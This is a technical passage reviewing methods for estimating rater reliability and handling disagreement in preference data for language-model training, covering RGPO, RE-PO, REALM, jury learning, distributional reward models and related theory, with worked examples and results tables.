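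When raters judge the ages of faces, it makes sense to reverse the answers of a rater who is consistently wrong, because each face has a true age. For preferences, developers can require each rater's estimated competence to be zero or higher, so that the model never reverses the votes of someone who persistently disagrees with the other raters.

### From confusion matrices to a weighted loss

Huang and colleagues' method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates reliability without using scores. It works on pairs with several labels each and has four steps.

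One method converts every label to "A is better", "tie" or "B is better", then fits the Dawid-Skene model, which gives each rater a three-by-three confusion matrix. A rater who avoids taking sides will have high probabilities in the tie column. The rater's reliability score q is the average of the three diagonal entries. Someone who always recognizes the better response but never calls a tie scores only 0.67, because their diagonal entry for ties is zero.

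Huang and colleagues write that estimating reliability and preferences together avoids unfairly penalizing raters who judge many ambiguous pairs. The tie category may help with this, but the Dawid-Skene model has no term for how difficult a pair is.

Next, RGPO takes the most probable latent preference for each pair and discards the pairs where that is a tie. For each remaining pair it measures how strongly the raters agree. It ignores tie votes and computes P, the share of the votes for A when each vote counts in proportion to the rater's q. The agreement score c and the training weight w are

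c = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

w = ½ (tanh(c/λ) + 1)

The score c is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The constant λ, which is 1 by default, controls how much the weights vary.

Finally, w multiplies the pair's loss in an existing training method. The main one is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model:

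loss = −w ln σ(b (m_chosen − m_rejected))

Here m is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the model in training to its probability under the original model, and b is a constant. The quantity inside σ serves as the Bradley-Terry score difference.

With equally reliable raters, RGPO gives a 3-to-2 vote a weight of 0.51 and a 5-to-0 vote 0.88, so a nearly even vote still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one. If the three raters in the majority have a q of 0.8 and the other two 0.5, the weight rises only to 0.56. The weighting reduces the effect of disputed pairs on training but doesn't change the target, since the loss still falls as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grows.

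### What RGPO improved

Huang and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each. Its 227 raters, some of them domain experts, averaged about 184 labels each. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons. The researchers added RGPO to DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and measured how often the trained models' responses beat those of older GPT-4 models on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 also gives a win rate corrected for length, but win rates do not measure whose preferences a model has learned.

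RGPO raised 32 of the 36 win rates, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. The four that fell were all for Qwen, and none fell by more than 1.1 points:

| Data | Training method | Measure | Without RGPO | With RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | Arena-Hard | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| MultiPref | IPO | Arena-Hard | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 40.3% | 39.8% |
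| HelpSteer2 | IPO | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 40.6% | 40.0% |

Ten of the 15 significant gains were with SimPO, and many of these only recovered performance lost in the training itself. On HelpSteer2, SimPO lowered Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% before preference training to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back to 26.1%. Eleven of the 18 win rates with RGPO on HelpSteer2 were below those of the original models, so although RGPO made training on these labels less harmful, a developer might have done better not to train on them.

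An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, used Llama and DPO on MultiPref. The table also includes a simpler filter that removes the 4% of labels where raters said they were guessing or not confident.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO with confidence filter | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
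| RGPO without reliability estimation | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without loss weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating reliability and choosing the pairs. Weighting the loss without that step gave almost no improvement. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because a win rate near 45% on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts has a standard error of about two points. When Huang and colleagues tried six values of λ between 0.5 and 3, the Arena-Hard win rate ranged from 44.3% to 46.6% with no clear pattern, but it always exceeded plain DPO's.

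### More ties and fewer training pairs

The estimation step changed the training data mainly by finding more ties. Majority vote left 12.3% of MultiPref pairs tied, while RGPO left 29.0% tied. On HelpSteer2, the share rose from 11.7% to 31.9%. Both procedures discard ties, so RGPO trained on 19% fewer MultiPref pairs. Each pass through the data also took 19% less time, so the smaller data set accounts for the gain in training efficiency that Huang and colleagues report.

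The gains might therefore come from dropping disputed pairs, regardless of who rated them. The confidence filter is a weak test of this because it removed so few labels. A better test would discard the same number of pairs using only the vote counts, but Huang and colleagues do not report one.

Reliability does decide some pairs that the votes alone don't. Four raters split evenly over two answers to the question "What are good ways to keep my food warm?", and RGPO labeled response A the winner. That choice matters little. But Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response and others the opposite one. The model can only label such a pair a win for one side or a tie, although a tie is supposed to mean that the responses are equally good. If it labeled the pet question a tie, the learner would receive neither Ana's view nor Ben's.

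Individual reliability scores can also mislead when a rater has labeled few pairs. On MultiPref the scores averaged 0.65, and most lay between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few raters scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that these were mainly people who had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a developer who dismissed everyone below 0.4 would mostly dismiss raters with too little data to judge. Smoothing each rater's confusion matrix toward the pool average would reduce this problem.

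HelpSteer2 has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in. All the first labels counted as one rater, all the second labels as another, and so on up to six. About 1,000 people worked on HelpSteer2, so each stand-in probably combines labels from many of them. The six reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the stand-ins capture real differences in how people rate.

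The way Wang and colleagues collected the data suggests another explanation. Every response had at least three raters, and more were added when the first three strongly disagreed, so the later places in the list probably contain a much larger share of disputed responses. The first three stand-ins gave higher and less variable ratings than the others, as one would expect if they saw the ordinary responses and the others mostly saw disputed ones. What RGPO learned about the raters may therefore reflect which pairs were disputed.

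## Separating rater error from differences in values

When raters hold different values, the single-truth assumption makes the larger group's view the correct answer, so a sincere minority looks inaccurate.

Suppose that 80% of raters hold one view and 20% hold another. The two views agree on half of the yes-or-no items and disagree on the other half, and everyone reports their own view 90% of the time. With many raters per item, the Dawid-Skene model takes the majority's view as the latent answer. Members of the minority match it 90% of the time on items where the views agree and 10% of the time on the others, so their estimated accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The model therefore gives them zero weight on every item, including the half on which they are as accurate as anyone else.

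Estimating reliability separately for each topic looks like a natural remedy. If the disputed items form their own topic, the log-odds weights become:

| How the model estimates reliability | Majority rater, all items | Minority rater, shared items | Minority rater, disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate per rater | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |
| One estimate per rater and topic | 2.20 | 2.20 | −2.20 |

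Minority raters regain their influence on items where they agree with everyone else, but on disputed items the model treats their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. The more minority raters take part, the more certain the model becomes that the majority is right, so they would hurt their own side less by not taking part.

A full confusion matrix gives a milder result if the disagreement runs in one direction. Suppose the minority considers all the disputed messages abusive and the majority considers them harmless. The groups agree on the remaining messages, half of which are abusive. In the fitted model, a minority rater labels 90% of abusive messages "abusive", but also 63% of harmless ones. It takes more than six "abusive" labels from the minority to balance one "harmless" label from the majority. The dispute would at least have been visible in plain label shares, since 26% of the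 labels on disputed messages go against the majority's view.

### The case for filtering

Some dissenting labels don't express the rater's values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness or a misunderstood instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that all the remaining labels reflect settled preferences, and they want developers to check whether a rater has a settled preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated.

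They looked for this instability in two data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100.

The first test used repeated items in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, answers with no preference behind them, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever feature stands out. They attributed four more to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view.

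This is good evidence that some scores mean nothing, but the clearest cases concern greetings. Eighteen of the 44 involved generic exchanges and only four involved value-laden content. The researchers classified none of those four as non-attitudes, though they based the classification partly on the type of content. For PRISM as a whole, they report that 136 of 683 similar pairs, or 20%, received inconsistent scores. The two responses differed in about half of those 136 pairs, so some of the differences in scores may have been justified.

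The second test used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts. A single researcher judged that the prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. In 71% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

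Ghafouri and colleagues base their headline result on a third measure, which uses no repeated or reworded items. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the person's ratings on that theme by the variance of an equal number of that person's ratings drawn at random from all themes. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points.

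Both figures overstate the effect of the filter. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and the less consistent half of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half that, 6.6 points. The flips come from simulations that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, flipped 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips are about 11%. The published 18.6% is close to the two sets of flips added together.

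Even 11% is enough to matter for a safety classifier, and it shows that the choice of raters changes the labels, but not that the remaining raters' views are more genuine. Suppose a rater scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in order of severity, and would give the same scores a month later. Her views are stable, but the spread within the theme can make her count as inconsistent. A rater who gives all five prompts a 95 has no variance. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were also stricter. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, and removing raters by any other trait linked to strictness would flip labels too. Removing half of the raters at random and counting the flips would be a useful control, but the paper does not report one.

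Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent raters would probably not remove people mainly from one social group, though it would still remove mostly permissive raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by their measures would improve a reward model.

### The case for keeping disagreement

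*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, cites evidence that people keep disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another even when researchers collect more ratings. If some of this disagreement is legitimate, a developer may want to keep each rater's view instead of estimating a single answer.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each rater would label a new item. The model's inputs are the text, the rater's identity, and traits such as gender, race and political affiliation. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

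They tested this on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from modeling differences between people in the same group. Among the racial groups tested, the standard model was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12 points, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

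Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analyzed changed an average of 13.6% of toxicity classifications. Pairs of raters disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose classification changed and 37% of the time on the others, so the choice of jury mattered more for comments that raters were more divided about.

Jury learning preserves who disagrees as well as how many, but someone has to choose the jury, and that choice can change the result. In the 80/20 example, proportional seating would give the minority two or three of the twelve seats, and it would lose nearly every disputed item under majority rule, whereas it would win nearly all of them with nine seats. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and they propose that organizations disclose the composition of their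 juries. Per-rater models also learn habits as readily as values. If the input includes each response's screen position, a model of Carl will predict that he picks the response on the right.

A developer who trains a single reward model on everyone's comparisons also chooses between groups, often without noticing. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity or the criterion they had in mind. They prove that with unlimited data, and with all pairs of responses compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives.

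The Borda count can contradict a majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A to B, and removing C would make A the winner. The larger group could also make A win by falsely ranking C above B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have an incentive to misreport in this way.

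The main example from Siththaranjan and colleagues is a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that including this information makes the chatbot one point less useful to 80% of users and 20 points more useful to the other 20%. It raises average usefulness by 3.2 points, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons. If the benefit were only 2 points, the information would lower the average by 0.4 points, and the comparisons would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Better reliability estimates wouldn't help, because nobody in this example has made a mistake.

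Their partial remedy is to give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They trained such a model on data in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The responses explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the model trained on only one kind of comparison, and this drop is a sign of hidden context. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their score distributions lowered this to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points.

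This method preserves how widely opinions differ, but not who holds them. The developer has to decide which part of the distribution to optimize, and optimizing the bottom gives a small group that objects strongly something like a veto. Random clicking also widens the distribution, so the method can't distinguish Ana's objection from Carl's carelessness. RGPO's lower weights for disputed pairs have the same limitation.

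### Why behavior alone cannot separate values from mistakes

It might seem that enough data about each rater would reveal which labels are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it would not. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behavior π, where

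p(R) = π

For any reward function R, some planner produces the observed behavior π, because one possible planner ignores R and always outputs π.

At least two explanations fit the minority rater's labels. She may hold the minority's view and report it 90% of the time, or she may hold the majority's view and get 90% of the disputed items wrong. Both predict the same labels on every item, so collecting more labels can't show which is right. The model with one reliability estimate per topic assumes the second.

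Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they show that absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that everything the person does is exactly what they want, so they never make mistakes. As with the sign ambiguity in reliability estimates, reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged, and it adds almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

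Yet people constantly judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that do not come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One, used in the Bradley-Terry model, is that people are more likely to choose the option they value more. Another is that nobody cares which side of the screen a response is on, which is very safe to assume and is enough to dismiss Carl's labels. Assuming that the majority is right about what is good would also settle the dispute, but only by assuming the answer.

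Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help too. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations. If an observer could see that she had estimated her odds from the cards and called because they were good, the first explanation would be much more plausible.

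For raters, the nearest equivalent is to ask for reasons. A rater who writes that hitting animals is wrong has probably expressed a value, while one who writes that Singapore is nine hours ahead of San Francisco has made a factual mistake. This depends on the further assumption that people know their reasons and report them honestly, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as question order.

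### When the minority knows more

A minority may also disagree because it is better informed. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes a method by Prelec and colleagues for such cases. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. In the standard example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the majority often wrongly answers yes.

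Suppose that 65% say yes and expect 85% of people to say the same. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is then about 80% yes and 20% no. Since 35% actually say no, "no" is more popular than predicted, and the method selects it. The method works here because the people who know the right answer expect many others to get it wrong, while those who are wrong expect most people to agree with them.

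Disagreements about values don't reliably have this structure. Suppose 20% of people think any physical discipline of pets is wrong, but people on average expect only 12% to think so. The minority's answer wins. If a publicity campaign then raises the average expectation to 25%, the majority's answer wins, although nobody has changed their mind about pets.

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare a rater's labels with other raters' labels. They are meant to reward honesty without an answer key. In one version, a rater who gives the same label as a randomly chosen peer earns 1 divided by that label's overall frequency, so matching on a rare label earns more. Suppose 10% of all labels are "abusive", and a rater recognizes a coded insult that most people would miss. She thinks a peer has a 30% chance of flagging it. The label "abusive" will earn her 0.3/0.1 = 3 on average,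 and "harmless" only 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. She therefore earns more by reporting honestly, even though she expects most people to disagree.

Her knowledge raises her payment because it makes her expect more flags than usual. If she objects to a message on grounds that few people share, she may expect only 5% of peers to flag it. Answering "abusive" honestly then earns her 0.5, while answering "harmless" earns her 1.06, so she earns more by hiding her view.

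### Tests with repeated items, reworded items and groups

A developer can test whether a rater with a low reliability estimate is careless, without first deciding whose values are right. The table shows the expected results for the 80/20 example if slips are independent.

| Measure | Coin-flipper | Majority rater | Minority rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same label when an item is repeated | 50% | 82% | 82% |
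| Agrees with majority raters | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| Agrees with minority raters | 50% | 50% | 82% |

Repeating items distinguishes raters who hold a minority view from raters who label at random, which measuring agreement with the majority can't do. A rater who reports their own view with probability r gives the same label twice with probability r² + (1 − r)². If a rater repeats their label 82% of the time, r is either 90% or 10%, and choosing 90% requires the normative assumption that people usually report their own view. The estimate doesn't use anyone else's labels, so being outnumbered doesn't lower it.

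Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At 5%, repeats add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. With 20 repeats, requiring at least 14 matches would fail about 5% of the honest raters in this example and pass about 6% of the coin-flippers. This test is accurate enough to decide whom to examine more closely, but not to dismiss people automatically.

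The developer should swap the positions of the two responses in some of the repeats, or Carl will pass with a perfect score. Close comparisons also need care, because someone who would choose A over B 75% of the time gives the same answer twice in only 62.5% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such a weak preference can still be worth learning from.

Reworded items test whether a judgment depends on the wording instead of the substance. The two versions have to mean the same thing. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" do not, because the second adds a criterion. Showing each version to different raters requires no extra labels, but comparing the averages can miss large changes in individual ratings. Two PluriHarms prompts about finding weaknesses in an app had average harm ratings of 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points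 apart. Detecting such changes requires the same person to rate both versions, preferably on different days.

Agreement among dissenters can show that they share a view. In the 80/20 example, a model that estimates minority raters are 50% accurate predicts that any two of them will agree half the time, but they agree 82% of the time. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) shows the same kind of pattern in real data. It charts how often pairs of workers gave similar answers, and three distinct groups appear on a subjective task and none on a more objective one. The paper's model gives each group its own "subjective truth" and treats departures from it as errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a diagnostic for whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or structured differences between individuals, which helps developers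 decide whether to combine labels or model raters separately.

Copying produces the same excess agreement, so the developer should first rule out shared accounts and similar causes. Chance can also produce groups that look consistent in the data used to find them. To guard against this, the developer can form the groups using half of the items and measure their agreement on the other half.

Raters who pass these tests can still be wrong. People who are mistaken about the time in Singapore will give the same wrong answer when the question is repeated or reworded, so checking factual answers still requires gold questions. Consistency tests also miss groups that understand "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, and rewriting the instructions if their interpretations differ.

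## Judging raters by the model's own predictions

Repeating items and collecting several labels per item both cost money, so many preference data sets have only one label for each comparison. No other rater has labeled the same pair, but a procedure can still compare the label with the learner's prediction, much as the classifier of Raykar and colleagues added its own prediction to the raters' labels. A particular label can then look wrong only if it contradicts the learner's prediction, which is based on the labels that raters gave to similar items and on whatever information the learner had before training.

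### When a label counts as probably wrong

RE-PO, the training method from Cao and colleagues, uses Crowd-BT's formula with a language model supplying the scores, so a rater reports the latent preference with probability r and the opposite one with probability 1 − r. Suppose that a rater prefers response A, while the learner gives probability p to the opposite answer, that B is better. Either A is better and the rater is right, which has probability (1 − p)r, or B is better and the rater is wrong, which has probability p(1 − r). The probability that the label is correct is therefore

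w = (1 − p)r / ((1 − p)r + p(1 − r))

The label is more likely wrong than right when p(1 − r) is larger than (1 − p)r. Multiplying out gives p − pr > r − pr, which simplifies to p > r. So RE-PO treats a label as probably wrong exactly when the learner's probability for the opposite answer, p, exceeds the rater's estimated reliability, r.

If the learner assigns 80% probability to the opposite answer and the rater's estimated reliability is 0.9, w is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. With a reliability of 0.7, w is 0.14/0.38, or 37%. A learner that is 95% confident in the opposite answer would favor that answer over either rater's label.

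RE-PO then trains the learner toward probability w for the rater's choice, instead of the ordinary target of 1. The learner currently gives A 20%, so even a target of 37% raises A's score. The strength of the update to the score difference is the target minus the current probability: 0.80 in ordinary training, 0.49 for the rater with a reliability of 0.9 and 0.17 for the one with 0.7. With DPO's loss, the direction of training reverses only if r is below one half, although Cao and colleagues write that a low w reverses it.

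As in Crowd-BT, the pull weakens as the learner becomes more confident, so the learner's most confident mistakes are the hardest to correct. If the learner assigns 99% probability to the opposite answer, a label from a rater with reliability 0.9 has a pull of only 0.07, compared with 0.99 in ordinary training.

### RE-PO's results

Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, IPO, SimPO and a related method, CPO. They ran each method on its own, with RE-PO, and with label smoothing, which treats every label as having the same small chance of being wrong. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

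| Model and method | Standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| Mistral, IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| Mistral, SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% |
| Mistral, CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% |
| Llama, DPO | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| Llama, IPO | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama, SimPO | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama, CPO | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

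RE-PO improved on the standard method in every row of the table, and the uncorrected win rates rose in every row too. But these data sets don't identify the raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's work. They therefore estimated a single reliability for each data set, and only the learner's predictions distinguished one label from another, so the gains can't have come from identifying the bad raters.

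MultiPref does identify its raters. When Llama was trained on it, using DPO with a separate reliability for each rater raised the length-corrected win rate from 36.7% with plain DPO to 41.1%. For Mistral, the rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from knowing which rater gave each label. A developer can easily measure that by adding a run on the same labels with one reliability shared by all raters.

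The size of the gain also depended on the settings. Mistral's seven-point improvement with DPO came with a starting reliability of 0.9. Starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave win rates of 30.9% to 31.4%, less than three points above standard DPO's 28.5%. When the reliability estimate adapted very slowly, the uncorrected win rate fell slightly below standard DPO's.

Some of the labels that RE-PO rated least likely to be correct do look like mistakes. One prompt asked only for the number of the category that a text about a film belonged to. Both responses gave the right number, but the one marked as better went on to classify a long series of other texts, some of them wrongly. RE-PO gave this label a 3.7% chance of being correct. A few such examples can't show how often RE-PO discounts correct labels. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2 can't either, because the judge is a language model that may share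 some of the learner's preferences.

### What the recovery theorem needs

Cao and colleagues' recovery proof assumes that the learner's probabilities exactly match the real distribution of preferences. The estimates then converge from any starting value between 0 and 1, as long as the learner's probabilities aren't 50/50 for every pair.

Suppose the learner falls short of this, but stays fixed and has the same confidence in its preferred answer on every pair. Suppose also that a rater is right 90% of the time and makes errors that are independent of the learner's.

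| Learner's confidence | How often the learner is right | Estimated reliability of the 90% rater |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 77% |
| 80% | 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 30% | 23% |

The rater is equally reliable in all four rows. In the second row, the learner's overconfidence alone lowers the rater's estimated reliability by 13 points, because the procedure counts disagreements caused by the learner's errors against the rater. In the last row, the estimate falls below one half, so training treats the rater's labels as evidence for the responses the rater rejected.

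Cao and colleagues acknowledge this danger, writing that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust incorrect labels and fail to remove the noise. They saw no such failure in their experiments, which started from models already trained to follow instructions. In a controlled test, they took GPT-4o's preferences as the truth, added errors at known rates, and found that the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones. Such errors imitate careless raters, so the test doesn't cover raters who consistently hold a view that the learner lacks.

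On MultiPref, the starting value mattered more than the theorem suggests. Most raters ended with an estimate near 1, and a minority ended much lower. As the starting value rose from 0.80 to 0.99, the majority's estimates moved closer to 1. A developer can use the low estimates to decide whose labels to examine, but a fixed cutoff would exclude different people depending on the starting value.

The training method affects how directly a bad starting model does harm. DPO calculates the learner's probability from how far training has moved the learner from the original model. This probability normally starts at 50% for every pair, so w starts equal to r and the first labels count almost equally. SimPO and CPO don't compare the learner with its original version, so the likelihoods the learner already assigns to the two responses affect the weights from the first batch.

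### One good rater among several bad ones

Relying on the learner has a real advantage when most of the raters are bad. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model to choose among K fixed options and learn a number β for each rater at the same time:

P(rater gives label y) = β P(learner predicts y) + (1 − β)/K

In this model, a rater's label follows the learner's prediction with probability β and is otherwise a random guess. MACE has the same structure, but it uses the latent answer instead of the prediction and a personal habit instead of the random guess. As in MACE, β is lower than the rater's accuracy. For example, if the learner is certain and always correct, a rater with β = 0.8 on a two-choice task is right 90% of the time.

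Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four data sets labeled by real people. The table shows the accuracy of the mid-sized model, Flan-T5-base, when trained on one label per item or on all available labels.

| Task | Plain, one label | REALM, one label | Plain, all labels | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
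| Toxic comments | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

With one label per item, majority vote and Dawid-Skene have no other labels to compare it with, and REALM beat plain training by up to 7.7 points. With all the labels, REALM beat Dawid-Skene by 0.7 to 3.2 points on the first three tasks. It made almost no difference on the emotion labels, which came from trained raters of similar quality.

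An ordinary crowd would probably show smaller gains than those in the first three rows, because Ghiasvand and colleagues selected the raters who agreed most and least with known answers. For personal attacks, they kept the best 150 and the worst 150 of 4,048 people.

They also simulated one good rater, who was right 90% of the time, and two bad ones, who were right 10% of the time. They tested this on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options. When each question had a label from only one of the three raters, REALM reached 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.1% for plain training and 59.6% for training on the true answers. When all three raters labeled every question, REALM got 56.6%, majority vote 43.0% and Dawid-Skene 19.4%, which is worse than guessing. Two of the three raters were also worse than guessing, which violates an assumption that Dawid-Skene relies on. With nine bad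 raters, REALM still got 53.2%, while plain training got 20.9%.

The good rater's labels stand out from random errors because they fit what the learner already knows and because the learner can predict them from the questions. When each bad rater made errors by a fixed rule instead of at random, REALM's average lead over plain training with the largest model fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points on the four tasks with more than two options. This is discouraging for data about values, where people who disagree with the learner usually do so in a consistent way.

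The estimates were poor on PIQA, a two-choice task about everyday physical problems. The 90% rater should have had a β of 0.8, but the estimate was 0.28. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the learner's prediction is hardest to tell apart from a random guess when there are only two options. The learner's own errors may also have contributed, since Flan-T5-base got only 66% of the test questions right. A fully confident learner with that accuracy would agree with an independent 90% rater 63% of the time, which the formula converts into a β of 0.25.

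REALM still ranked the raters correctly on PIQA, and the largest model got 76.5% right with it, compared with 26.3% with plain training. On a two-choice task, raters who are right 10% of the time pick the one wrong answer 90% of the time, so plain training taught the model the wrong answers. But with the mid-sized model, REALM's accuracy fell from 65.7% to about 42% or less when the rater scores adapted too slowly, because the model had already learned from the bad labels. With nine bad raters, it was 43.6%. Pairwise preferences also have two options, so a developer who uses this method on them should expect the scores to give at most a ranking of the raters.

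Estimates can also be too high. In a long run on ARC, a set of four-choice science questions, the 90% rater's β rose from 0.58 to 1.00, above the 0.87 that the formula implies. By then the learner had trained on the same labels about 95 times, and it may have begun to reproduce that rater's mistakes.

### Negative trust and reversed rewards

REALM can reduce a rater's weight to zero but can't make it negative. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents TriTrust, which allows negative weights. TriTrust learns a reward for simulated robots and similar control tasks from comparisons between two recordings of behavior. It uses the scaled model's formula, with a neural network supplying the scores and a trust value α replacing each rater's competence.

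Let ΔR be the current reward of the first recording minus that of the second, and let y be 1 if the rater prefers the first and 0 otherwise. Each comparison changes the rater's trust in proportion to

(y − σ(α ΔR)) ΔR

Suppose α is 0.5, the rater prefers the first recording, and the current reward model scores it 2 points higher than the second. The expression equals (1 − 0.73) × 2 = 0.54, so trust in the rater rises. If the model instead scores the first recording 2 points lower, the same choice gives (1 − 0.27) × (−2) = −1.46, and trust falls. A rater therefore gains or loses trust depending on what the reward model has learned so far, whether or not it is right.

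If the reward is backward, good raters get negative trust and saboteurs get positive trust. Because of the sign ambiguity, this mistake can't be detected from the labels, and a system that optimizes the reversed reward learns to do the opposite of what the good raters wanted.

Hosseini and colleagues try to prevent this by controlling the start of training. They set the reward to zero everywhere and trust every rater equally, so the first update is close to an equal vote. That update points in the right direction if reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones, which they call the reliable-majority condition. They simulated four raters, each comparing their own 256 pairs, and counted how often the learned reward had the right direction over 200 runs.

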